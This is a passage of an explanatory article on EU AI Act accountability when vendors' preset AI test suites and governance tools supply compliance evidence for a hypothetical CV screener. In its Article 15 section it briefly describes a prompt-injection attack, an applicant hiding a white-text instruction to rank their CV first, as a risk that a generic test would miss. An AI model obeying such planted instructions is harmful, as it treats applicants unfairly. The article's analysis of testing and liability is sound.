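# Accountability when vendors' ready-made tests support claims of AI regulatory compliance

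## How does a platform's ready-made test become compliance evidence?

Laws on artificial intelligence increasingly require companies to test their systems and record the results. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main testing and documentation requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include software for filtering job applications. A company can write the tests itself, pay a specialist to write them, or use ready-made ones. Cloud platforms offer preset evaluations alongside their tools for building AI applications, and governance-software firms connect the results to lists of legal requirements, producing a report for the company's compliance file. If the test was poor and the system harms someone, several businesses will have contributed to that report, and it is not obvious which of them is accountable.

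### Test suites, questionnaires and audits

A test suite is a package of test cases, metrics and pass marks for evaluating an AI system. The test cases are the inputs, which can be questions, documents or simulated attacks. The metric is what is measured, such as the share of answers that contain discriminatory language. A scorer, which Microsoft calls an "evaluator", gives each output a value, and the pass mark is the value that separates success from failure.

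Some scorers are ordinary code, such as the F1 score, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a correct reference answer. Others use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's outputs. Microsoft lists 36 built-in evaluators of both kinds for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, ranging from fluency to violent content. The one closest to discrimination law is "Hate and Unfairness", which checks for biased, discriminatory or hateful content. None is specific to hiring, although customers can write their own evaluators. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, points out that even with automation, someone has to choose which definition of fairness applies and where to set the pass mark.

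With a questionnaire-style compliance checker, staff answer questions about what they have done or mark tasks complete on a list, and the tool never runs the AI system. Purview Compliance Manager, another Microsoft product, is largely of this type. Microsoft's *Build and manage assessments in Compliance Manager* describes templates for more than 360 regulations, including the AI Act. Each template divides a regulation into controls (single requirements), and each control into "improvement actions", which may be technical settings or office tasks such as adopting a workplace policy. A control counts as "passed" when at least one of its actions has passed and any others have passed or are out of scope. Some technical actions use automatic signals from the customer's software. Many actions rely on people recording that they did the work, according to Rencore's *Managing and monitoring your EU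 AI Act compliance with Compliance Manager*, a hands-on account from August 2026. Rencore, which sells a complementary product, warns that a green assessment means only that people marked the tasks complete.

In an outside audit, someone from another organisation may choose different tests, ask for data and question staff. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* that AI auditing still lacks shared terminology and stable standards for what counts as an audit. When a vendor advertises "audit-ready" results, the phrase can only mean that records exist for an auditor to read, not that an auditor has read them.

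### The parties

A hypothetical staffing firm builds a CV-screening system on a cloud platform, using another company's language model. The system reads a CV and a job description, scores the applicant and writes a short explanation for the recruiter. Before selling the system, the firm runs the platform's suite of 200 preset test cases, sees no failures, and files the report as proof of testing.

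| Party | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the underlying AI model | The company behind the language model |
| Platform | Hosts models and the tools for building on them | The cloud company |
| Test vendor | Supplies the test suite | The same cloud company |
| Provider | Develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name | The staffing firm |
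| Deployer | Uses a system under its authority in a professional capacity | The employer that buys the system |
| Assessor | Checks whether the system meets the legal requirements | The firm's own staff, or an outside body |
| Regulator | Enforces the law | A national authority |
| Affected person | Lives with the outcome | The job applicant |

Under the AI Act, the staffing firm is a "provider" if it supplies the system under its own name, even though one company trained the model and another wrote the test. Its client, which uses the system to sort applicants, is a "deployer". If the firm also uses the system to screen candidates, it is both. Providers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties, as Docker's *What Does EU AI Act Compliance Require?* explains. Under the 2026 amendments, those duties will apply to standalone high-risk systems such as this one from 2 December 2027.

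One company can also fill several of the other roles. Microsoft runs a platform, writes evaluators for it, and hosts the judge models that do some of the scoring.

### From a legal requirement to a filed result

In May 2025 Microsoft announced links between Foundry's evaluators and three governance products: its own Compliance Manager, and the platforms of Credo AI and Saidot, two companies that sell software for managing AI risk and compliance. Sameki (2025), in *How Azure AI Foundry and Partners Simplify Governance Without Slowing Developers Down*, sets out the division of labour. Compliance staff use the governance product to decide what to test and why, and developers use Foundry to run the tests. The process goes roughly as follows:

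1. Compliance staff choose a law or framework, such as the AI Act, and the governance product expresses it as controls or as an evaluation plan.
2. The software matches each item in the plan to one of Microsoft's evaluators.
3. A developer runs the evaluator on the AI system's outputs, with sample code that comes ready to use.
4. The result appears in Foundry, where developers can see what passed and failed, and also in the governance product, where it becomes evidence.
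5. Compliance staff approve the system, ask for changes or order a further review.

The second step is the most important legally because it turns a requirement in a statute into a particular measurement. According to Credo AI's documentation, the integration adds 19 controls to a customer's library, each tied to a single Microsoft evaluator. The control MSFT-HATEUNFAIR, for instance, uses the evaluator for hateful and unfair content to "establish and apply fairness testing and validation framework". Eight of the 19 controls serve "performance testing", and their evaluators measure how well a text reads or how closely it resembles a reference text.

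For the staffing firm, MSFT-HATEUNFAIR would be the closest match to a legal requirement about discrimination. Judging by Microsoft's description, that evaluator examines the system's written output. A CV screener could write courteous, neutral explanations for every applicant while scoring women lower than equally qualified men, and an evaluator that reads only the explanations would not detect the difference in scores.

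The third step requires considerable input from the customer, because Credo AI's integration presets only the scorer and its link to a control. The customer supplies the test data, a file of outputs from its own system, and picks the judge model for evaluators that need one (Credo AI's instructions use OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini as an example). A developer then pastes these details into a short program attached to the control. Running the program starts the evaluation, sends the result to Foundry and also files it against the evidence requirement in Credo AI.

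Three businesses shape the evidence. Credo AI chose which evaluator would stand for which control, Microsoft built the evaluator, and the customer picked the data. Any one of those choices could make the test inadequate. In the staffing example, the platform also picks the 200 test cases, so the customer no longer makes that choice.

Saidot's version starts from risks instead of controls. It connects to the customer's list of models on Microsoft's cloud, shows risks already identified for those models, and generates an evaluation plan for the particular use. The team runs the plan in Foundry and reviews the results in Saidot. Sameki describes the Compliance Manager version as letting customers attach evidence from their AI application to the relevant regulatory control, so the test results and the checklist are in one place.

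### What Microsoft promises, and what it has released

Sameki lists a shorter time to compliance and "comprehensive documentation for regulatory audits" among the advantages, and tells developers that they will no longer have to guess which metric applies. Microsoft went further six months later, when *Announcing New Microsoft Purview Capabilities to Protect GenAI Agents* (Ranganathan, 2025) described a new integration between Compliance Manager and Foundry. The integration offered "one-click assessments" of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) against the AI Act and other frameworks. It would also monitor controls for fairness, safety and transparency and eliminate "manual mapping". Sameki is more cautious about the law itself and says that customers can use Foundry's features to "help comply" with AI regulations, but does not promise that a system with passing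 results is lawful.

The one-click version has taken longer to arrive than the announcement suggested. Microsoft's public product roadmap (Microsoft, 2025) listed a preview for December 2025. Microsoft later moved the general release from August to October 2026, and the roadmap entry was still marked "In development" on 26 August 2026. Microsoft's documentation from mid-2026 lists Compliance Manager as supported for Foundry, but the support it describes consists of regulatory templates, with no mention of evaluator results. Rencore wrote that same August that Compliance Manager can use signals from Foundry "in supported configurations", and advised customers to check their own licences and settings.

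Reports can also end up in the same file without automatic mapping. Microsoft's *Establish AI Compliance Documentation*, a workshop guide, tells customers to combine a Compliance Manager assessment with reports from Foundry as a way to satisfy auditors and answer regulators' inquiries. These Foundry reports show which models a company has deployed, in which regions, with what settings, and how much they are used. That information is useful to an inspector, but it doesn't measure whether a model does its job well or treats people fairly.

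In March 2026 a Microsoft employee posting as skohlmeier (2026) announced in *Generally Available* the full release of Foundry's evaluation tools, though customers' own evaluators remained in preview. Testing a system once before launch has real value, skohlmeier writes, but platforms later update the underlying models, developers change the instructions, and real users send inputs that nobody thought to put in the test set. The staffing firm's report on 200 cases describes its system only on the day of the test, and Microsoft would advise the firm to keep testing on live traffic.

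The newest addition is a compliance dashboard for companies that run many agents, which Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* introduced on 18 November 2026. The dashboard draws on three other Microsoft services, including Purview. "Compliance" here mostly means compliance with the customer's own policies, such as which models its developers may use and which safety filters they must switch on. On the same day, Microsoft announced "rubric evaluators", which turn a customer's specifications and safety policies into tests that a judge model scores. These could fit a CV screener much better than a generic test for hateful content, if someone at the staffing firm knows what to write in the specification.

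### Comparable products

Microsoft has competitors in this market. Modulos' *AI governance that runs on a schedule* advertises a tool that ensures "a test result lands on the control it proves". Its sample code takes a fairness figure of 0.92 for an insurance-claims system from the customer's own software and sends it to the tool. Openlayer classifies each AI system by risk, sets the amount of testing accordingly and generates audit evidence automatically as the tests run.

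COMPL-AI, an open-source suite from ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, comes closest to a fixed exam. Buscemi and colleagues report that its creators derived 18 technical requirements from the AI Act and attached 27 language-model benchmarks to them. At its launch, INSAIT announced that many well-known models scored only around 50% on the cybersecurity and fairness benchmarks, so a ready-made suite need not be easy to pass. But COMPL-AI tests general language models, so a good score for the model inside a CV screener would not show how the screener ranks applicants.

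### Why companies buy them

Many buyers lack the expertise to test for compliance themselves. A developer who can build a CV screener may not know what evidence a discrimination lawyer would want, and the lawyer may not know how to measure anything in a language model. Vendors market their tools to these buyers. Microsoft's *Achieve End-to-End Observability in Azure AI Foundry* (2025) advertises a tool that simulates attacks on an AI system with "no specialized expertise required". In January 2026, Microsoft justified another Purview integration by citing teams that had spent months on compliance controls its products already offered.

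Companies also lack agreed figures to test against. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. Buscemi and colleagues find that metrics and thresholds vary across sectors and levels of risk, that different tools produce results that are hard to compare, and that industry surveys link unclear rules to delayed investment and uneven preparation. The staffing firm can use a vendor's preset metric and pass mark instead of choosing and defending its own, but it may still have to explain why the vendor's choice was right.

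Ready-made tests can also be cheap to run. In May 2025 Microsoft charged an estimated $20 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for evaluations with a judge model (a token is a fragment of text, typically a short word or part of one). If each of the staffing firm's 200 cases took 2,000 tokens to read and 300 to score, running one evaluator on all of them would cost about $12. The tests can be easy to buy, too. Credo AI sells its product through Microsoft's marketplace, where customers need no separate contract and can pay with money they have already committed to spend on Microsoft's cloud. To create a test designed for the task, the firm would have to collect realistic CVs, agree with its lawyers on what a fair ranking looks like, and pay experienced recruiters to say which applicants the system should have put first.

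## What does the EU AI Act require of tests, and who must vouch for them?

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system is responsible to regulators for testing it. The staffing firm in the example has to choose suitable tests for its CV screener, run them before launch, keep the results and sign a declaration that the screener meets the law. Nobody outside the firm has to look at the tests before the screener goes on sale. The Act is much less clear about the vendor that wrote the test suite, because only one provision might bind the vendor and lawyers can read it in two ways.

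High-risk systems fall into two main categories. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. The second covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

### When the duties begin

Neither category has to comply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators said that the technical standards for companies were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. A standard on quality management came out in October 2026, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month, listed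 the rest as still in development.

Under Article 111, systems that reach the market before those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly. A recital to the amending regulation (an explanatory paragraph before a law's articles) adds that if one unit is sold before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. The staffing firm could therefore sell its first copy in November 2027 and go on selling the same design without ever completing the Act's test file. If it intended the screener for public authorities, it would have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stayed the same. The exemption may also be easy to lose for a product built on someone else's language model, since replacing the model could count as a significant design change.

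### What the provider has to test

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the amendments left the central testing duty in Article 9 unchanged. A provider must test a high-risk system before launch, and earlier in development where appropriate, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. Fixing the threshold in advance stops a company from seeing its results and then choosing a pass mark it can reach. A vendor's preset pass mark meets this condition if the customer adopts it before running the test. It may still be unsuitable for the intended purpose, because the vendor set it without knowing what the customer's system would be used for.

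The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold". One natural reading is a maximum error rate with a stated level of confidence. Suppose the staffing firm decides that its screener may mishandle at most 1% of applications, and wants 95% confidence that the screener meets that limit. If the firm tests *n* randomly chosen applications and finds no errors, 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least 299. The platform's 200 error-free results would be too few, even if its preset cases resembled real applicants' CVs.

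Article 10 requires testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, as free of errors as possible, and suited to the setting where customers will use the system. The provider's data practices must also cover where the data came from and how it was collected and labelled. The platform's 200 cases seem to fit the Act's definition of testing data, which is data used to evaluate a system independently and confirm its expected performance before launch. If so, the staffing firm needs to know how the platform assembled them, and only the platform can provide that information.

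Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as a CV with scrambled columns. Cybersecurity includes resisting inputs designed to make the model fail. For example, an applicant might add an instruction to rank their CV first, hidden in white text. A test suite that checks only for offensive language would not include this attack. In the instructions for use, the provider must also state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, so customers will see part of the test results.

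Article 17 requires providers to have a written quality management system, a set of internal policies and procedures for keeping the product compliant. It must describe the tests the provider will run before, during and after development, and how often. If the provider does not fully apply harmonised standards (European standards written at the Commission's request to support the law), the system must also describe what the provider will do instead. The staffing firm could name the platform's test suite here. Smaller companies may scale their procedures to their size but must keep the same degree of rigour.

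The results go into the technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV lists. It must contain test logs and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons", along with the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory effects. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics are appropriate for the particular system. A report downloaded from a governance product can supply the scores and the date, but the explanation is difficult to automate because somebody has to connect the vendor's metric to what the screener does. Small and medium-sized companies may provide the documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission must produce.

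Annex IV does not identify the "responsible persons". In the staffing firm, they might be the developer who ran the suite and the manager who approved the result. If the vendor ran the test, one of its employees could perhaps sign the report too, but that signature would not transfer the provider's legal duties.

### Who checks the tests before launch

A conformity assessment establishes whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 determines whether the provider carries out the assessment alone, under "internal control", or needs a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state.

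| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider, through internal control |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems in Annex III | A notified body |
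| AI in regulated products | The manufacturer or a notified body, depending on the product's own safety law |

For the staffing firm, internal control and the formalities around it involve these steps:

1. The firm verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines its own technical documentation, including the test reports, and decides whether the screener meets the requirements.
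3. It checks that its development process and its plans for monitoring the screener after launch match the documentation.
4. It draws up and signs an EU declaration of conformity.
5. It adds the CE marking, the symbol that companies put on many products sold in the EU, and registers the screener in an EU database.
6. It keeps the documentation and the declaration available to authorities for ten years.

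The provider formally vouches for the system in the declaration. Under Article 47, it assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration, which Annex V requires to state that it is issued under the provider's "sole responsibility". Annex V also requires a notified body's details, if one took part, but not a test vendor's. The firm can mention the platform's test suite in the supporting file, but only the firm vouches for the system in the declaration.

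A CE marking on hiring software therefore means that the provider has declared the product compliant. For purely digital products, the marking can be digital, reachable through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number accompanies the marking. A CV screener will normally have no such number, so a buyer can quickly see that no outside assessor approved it.

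Biometric systems, which include those that identify people at a distance, sort them by physical features or infer their emotions, currently face stricter checks than hiring software. Their providers can choose internal control, which means assessing the system themselves, only if they have applied harmonised standards or Commission specifications for the Act's technical requirements. Most of those standards do not exist yet, and unless they arrive in time, providers will need an outside assessment by a notified body. When the customer will be a police, immigration or asylum authority, a market surveillance authority (a public body that enforces product rules) does the assessment instead.

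Under Annex VII, a notified body can ask the provider for further evidence or tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can get access to the training and testing data and, as a last resort, to the trained model. The Act lets the Commission extend this procedure to other Annex III uses, including hiring. Unless the Commission does so, no notified body will check the staffing firm's 200 cases before launch.

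For AI in regulated products, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the product's own safety law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), whether such AI is high-risk depends on whether the product faces "enhanced regulatory scrutiny", even if the law does not make a notified body compulsory. Many businesses had assumed that their AI would escape the high-risk rules if they could assess the product themselves, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*.

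The July amendments reduced the effect of that view. Manufacturers do not have to hire a notified body merely because a product contains high-risk AI. If the product law lets them assess the product themselves after applying harmonised standards, they still can, as long as they have also applied standards or Commission specifications covering all of the AI Act's technical requirements. Legislators also moved machinery out of this procedure. The Commission will instead write AI requirements into the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

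### What notified bodies owe

When a notified body takes part, Article 31 of the Act requires it to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors must not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk systems. They must also avoid work that could compromise their judgement, particularly consultancy.

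A notified body may subcontract parts of its work if the provider agrees. It must ensure that the subcontractor meets the requirements of Article 31 and must inform its own supervising national authority. Under Article 33, the notified body remains fully responsible for the subcontractor's work. It must also carry appropriate liability insurance, unless the member state assumes the liability or performs the assessment itself.

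If a notified body paid a cloud company to test a biometric system, the cloud company would be a subcontractor and have to satisfy the independence rules. That would be difficult for a company that develops high-risk AI of its own. If the notified body only licensed the cloud company's software and ran it with its own staff, the arrangement would look more like buying a measuring instrument, and the subcontracting rules would probably not apply. The notified body would still need enough expertise to judge the software's quality.

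None of this applies to a vendor whose customer uses internal control. The cloud company can write the test suite, host the screener, sell the staffing firm other compliance products and offer a competing screener without breaking the Act's independence rules. It also does not need insurance for inadequate tests. The Act regulates outside assessors because their decisions give access to the market, whereas a vendor's report is formally only material for the provider's own decision. But if the staffing firm has nobody who can evaluate the test, the vendor's report may in practice determine that decision.

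### When a customer becomes the provider

An employer that buys the screener is normally a deployer. Under Article 25(1), it takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although the two companies can agree to divide the obligations differently. It also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the system, or changes the purpose of an AI system that wasn't high-risk in a way that makes it so. An employer that instructs a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider by changing the chatbot's purpose.

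A modification is "substantial" if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the technical requirements or changes the intended purpose. Suppose an employer retrains the screener on its own past hiring decisions. That could easily affect accuracy and bias, so the employer would probably need a new conformity assessment, with new tests because the staffing firm's report would describe the system before retraining.

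The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but the July amendments specify the help it owes the new provider, including adequate technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted access for testing and validation. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. If the maker of the general-purpose chatbot put this in its terms, the employer would have to prove compliance without a right to the maker's records.

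Deployers that remain deployers have lighter duties under Article 26. They must:

- follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system;
- make sure that the data they feed into it is relevant and sufficiently representative, where they control that data;
- monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months;
- stop using it, and tell the provider and the authorities, if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

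Employers must also tell workers' representatives and affected workers before using such a system in the workplace, and deployers must inform the people whose applications it helps to decide. Article 26 does not require the employer to repeat the provider's tests, but monitoring could reveal that a test was flawed. If the employer discovers that the screener discriminates unlawfully, this probably counts as a "serious incident", because the Act's definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The employer would then have to notify the provider and the market surveillance authority.

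Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do this before using most Annex III systems. Companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must do it too. A city council using a CV screener would need an assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same product would not. Deployers must describe who might be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. They may rely on the provider's existing assessment if the cases are similar.

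The European Commission's AI Office is preparing its own questionnaire for this purpose. The Commission published *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* on 16 November 2026. It is inviting comments until 15 January 2027 and has promised an online tool for filling in the final version. Deployers will have to use the template and send the results to the authorities. Like the compliance checkers described earlier, the template collects answers without running the AI system, so its reliability will depend on what deployers already know about the system they bought.

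### Does the Act bind the test vendor?

Most of the Act's duties fall on "operators", which Article 3 defines as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives (companies that act in the EU for foreign providers). Selling a test suite doesn't by itself make a company an operator. The vendor's main legal exposure comes from Article 25(4), which covers a "third party" supplying AI systems, models, tools, services, components or processes that are "used or integrated in" a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

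Whether a test suite is used "in" a high-risk system is open to argument. A narrow reading covers only things that work inside the finished product, such as the language model or code that extracts text from CVs. The staffing firm runs the suite on its screener from outside, and no part of the suite remains in the product it sells. A vendor could also cite Article 2(8), which excludes testing before launch from the Act's scope. That argument is limited, since Article 9 requires providers to test before launch, but it might help a company that only supplies tests.

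The broader reading relies on the agreement's purpose, which is to let the provider "fully comply". A provider can't fully comply without testing, and it may need the vendor's help to explain a test. Recital 88 also mentions model testing and evaluation among the purposes for which outside companies supply tools and services. But it describes the provider incorporating what they supply into the AI system, and a recital cannot create a duty that the article doesn't contain.

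The second part of Article 25(4) provides a further clue. It allows the AI Office to recommend model contract terms for suppliers whose tools are "used for or integrated into" high-risk systems, and "used for" easily covers a test suite. The sentence containing the duty says "in" instead. One side can argue that legislators meant the same suppliers in both places and worded one of them carelessly. The other can reply that the European Union kept "in" when it rewrote that sentence in July 2026 to add AI models to the list of things supplied.

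The broader reading serves the provision's purpose better, but a vendor contesting a penalty could make a good argument from the wording. That argument is weaker if the customer keeps the evaluator running on live outputs, as Microsoft recommends, because an evaluator that scores every explanation the screener writes and blocks the bad ones looks much more like something used in the system. The same vendor could then owe an agreement for continuous monitoring but not for a one-off test, even if both used identical software.

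Even on the broader reading, the Act requires the parties to agree on information and assistance but does not require the vendor to show that its test suite is valid for the customer's purpose. A useful agreement would cover how the vendor assembled the test cases, how well its judge model agrees with human experts, which failures the suite is known to miss, and when the vendor changes the scoring. Article 25(4) lists none of these and does not require individual negotiation, so a cloud company could try to satisfy it with a page of standard terms.

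The duty does not apply to tools, other than general-purpose AI models, that a company makes available to the public under a free and open-source licence. If the staffing firm downloaded COMPL-AI, the open-source suite mentioned earlier, its creators would not have to sign anything. The exemption protects researchers who publish tools without payment, and users can inspect the test cases, but the provider alone must find any faults. A paid service built around an open-source suite would be harder to fit within the exemption, because the vendor supplies it on commercial terms.

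#### Can an authority fine the vendor?

Article 99 sets maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the provider's main duties. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies and, since July, to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". A provider risks this fine if its system fails the technical requirements or if it skips the conformity assessment. Notified bodies and deployers face the same maximum for breaching most of their duties.

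In July 2026 legislators added a new entry to the list, covering the obligations of "providers and operators" under Article 25(2) and (4). The duty in Article 25(4) applies to a provider and a third-party supplier. The new entry already names providers, so "operators" seems meant to include the supplier. If so, a test vendor that refuses to make an agreement risks a fine.

The definition of "operator" in Article 3 supports the opposite reading, since its list does not include third-party suppliers. The word would still have an effect under this narrower reading, because a supplier may also be a distributor or product manufacturer, and Article 25(2) imposes duties on a company that is no longer the provider of a given system. The EU Court of Justice held in *Könecke* (1984) that a penalty, even a non-criminal one, needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. A vendor that only sells tests could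 make a strong case that this provision does not meet that standard.

Some vendors might be operators for another reason. An evaluator that uses a judge model infers a score from text, so it may itself be an "AI system" under the Act's broad definition. The company that markets it would then be a provider, although not of a high-risk system. The F1 score is a fixed formula and would probably not qualify. A vendor's exposure to fines could then depend on whether it scored answers with a language model or with arithmetic, which would be strange because the customer needs the same information about either. The Act generally attaches an operator's duties to a particular system, though an authority might still argue that a large cloud company is an operator because it provides other AI systems.

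On any of these readings, the vendor's fine would be for failing to make the required agreement. A vendor that signs a complete agreement and then supplies a poor test has not obviously broken Article 25(4). It might have broken its contract or owe compensation under civil law, but customers and injured people would have to bring those claims.

#### Guidance from the Commission

The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25, which could settle much of this in practice. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* that the AI Office would address classification first and supply-chain duties separately. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced that the Commission would develop guidance on various practical matters that year. A Commission notice, *Supporting the implementation of the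 AI Act with clear guidelines*, listed supply-chain responsibilities and substantial modification among the planned topics. It also recorded requests for clearer guidance on the exemption for research and testing before launch.

*High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the draft that appeared in May covered only which systems are high-risk. The guidelines on Article 25 had apparently not followed by early December 2026. They will not bind the courts, and only the EU Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Any model contract terms from the AI Office will be voluntary, but they could still help a staffing firm with little bargaining power, which could ask a cloud company to accept an official text instead of one written by the firm's own lawyer.

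### What authorities can demand and test

Because the staffing firm uses another company's language model, a national market surveillance authority would normally supervise it. If the authority makes a reasoned request, the firm must provide all the information and documentation needed to demonstrate compliance. Under Article 74, the authority can also get full access to the data used to train and test the system, remotely if appropriate. It can demand the source code if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted tests and audits based on the other material, or found them insufficient. A company that gives an authority false or incomplete information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

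Authorities can choose their own tests rather than accept the provider's. General EU rules on product enforcement let them inspect premises without notice, buy products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. An authority could pose as an employer, submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and compare the scores. That would reveal the discrimination that the platform's check for hateful language could not detect. The Commission must also designate testing centres to support national authorities, which may lack the specialists or equipment to examine a language model.

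A rejected applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority, though the Act does not guarantee an investigation. Under the amended Article 77, national bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation through the authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. If the documents do not show whether discrimination has occurred, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system, and the authority must do so within a reasonable time.

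The AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For example, it would supervise a cloud company's CV screener built on the company's own model. The July amendments let the AI Office order access to the system and explanations of it, inspect premises, and appoint independent experts and auditors. It can fine these companies for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including those not listed in Article 99. It can also impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply with its orders. When a system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside assessment before launch, the Commission takes charge of the assessment and delegates the work to a notified body.

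It is less certain that an authority investigating the staffing firm could demand records from its test vendor. Article 74 gives authorities a right to access records from providers, and the firm can hand over only what it has. It would have its test logs, but perhaps not the vendor's internal study of how often the judge model makes mistakes. The general enforcement rules define an "economic operator" to include anyone with legal duties relating to the manufacture or supply of a product. If Article 25(4) does bind test vendors, an authority could argue that this definition covers them and ask for the study directly. Otherwise, the authority would have to rely on the firm having a contractual right to the study.

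## What do standards bodies decide about tests, and do they answer for weak standards?

The AI Act requires providers to choose tests and pass marks that suit their systems, and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. In principle, a standard could specify what the staffing firm must measure in its CV screener, how many test cases to use and how many errors to accept. As of late October 2026, no standard with legal effect under the Act did so. The only one with that status covers quality management, and a 2025 draft of it left each provider to set its own pass marks.

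### How a standard acquires legal effect

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including several outside the EU. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which drafts the standards for the AI Act. The European Commission described the process in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The main steps are:

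1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, which sets out what the standards must cover.
2. Experts appointed by the national bodies draft the text in JTC 21 and try to reach consensus. Commission officials attend as observers, without a vote.
3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to public comment, and their members later vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request.
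5. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard, which means publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

The Commission often hires outside consultants for the fourth step, but it is using its own staff for the AI standards. The staff work from the consultants' checklist. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance objectively. In February 2025 about a dozen officials did a trial review of all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

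The Commission also considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the Act's rules on quality management. It decided that the standard's concept of risk and overall objective were too different from the Act's. Many companies advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but these do not give them a presumption of conformity with the Act.

The work is well behind schedule. According to the European Parliament, the Commission first requested it in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the Commission's extension to August 2025.

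### What the presumption of conformity does

Once the Commission has cited a standard, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means a market surveillance authority must start by assuming that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Standards remain voluntary, but a provider that uses other methods has to show for itself that they satisfy the Act.

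Manufacturers who rely on cited standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding law, but an authority can rebut this presumption with evidence, such as its own tests of the system. The European Commission therefore overstated the effect when it told the Ombudsman that these manufacturers are "automatically deemed compliant". The presumption is also limited to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", according to the Commission's 2025 standardisation request.

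The Act allows for the possibility that a cited standard is inadequate. When a national authority restricts a high-risk system and notifies the Commission, Article 79 requires the authority to indicate the cause of the problem, and one of the listed causes is a shortcoming in a harmonised standard.

Article 42 creates a separate presumption, about data, that does not depend on a standard. If a provider trains and tests its system on data reflecting the specific setting where customers will use it, the Act presumes that the provider meets the requirement to take that setting into account. The staffing firm would struggle to claim this presumption for the platform's 200 preset cases, because the platform wrote them for customers in general.

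### The standards in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC approved the quality management standard, EN 18286, in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026) and published it that summer. It had no legal effect until the Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, a date logged by the technology regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Between publication and citation, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* said that the standard "changes everything" and that companies would have a clearer route to showing conformity, especially with Article 17.

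The presumption that comes with EN 18286 covers only Article 17(1), which lists what a quality management system must contain, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. It does not cover the next part of Article 11(1), which requires the documentation to show that the system meets the technical requirements. An authority would therefore presume that the staffing firm has a current file, but not that the test reports in it show the system meets those requirements.

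The standards that deal with the system itself are less advanced. The table below uses a list from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft quality management standard released for public comment. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

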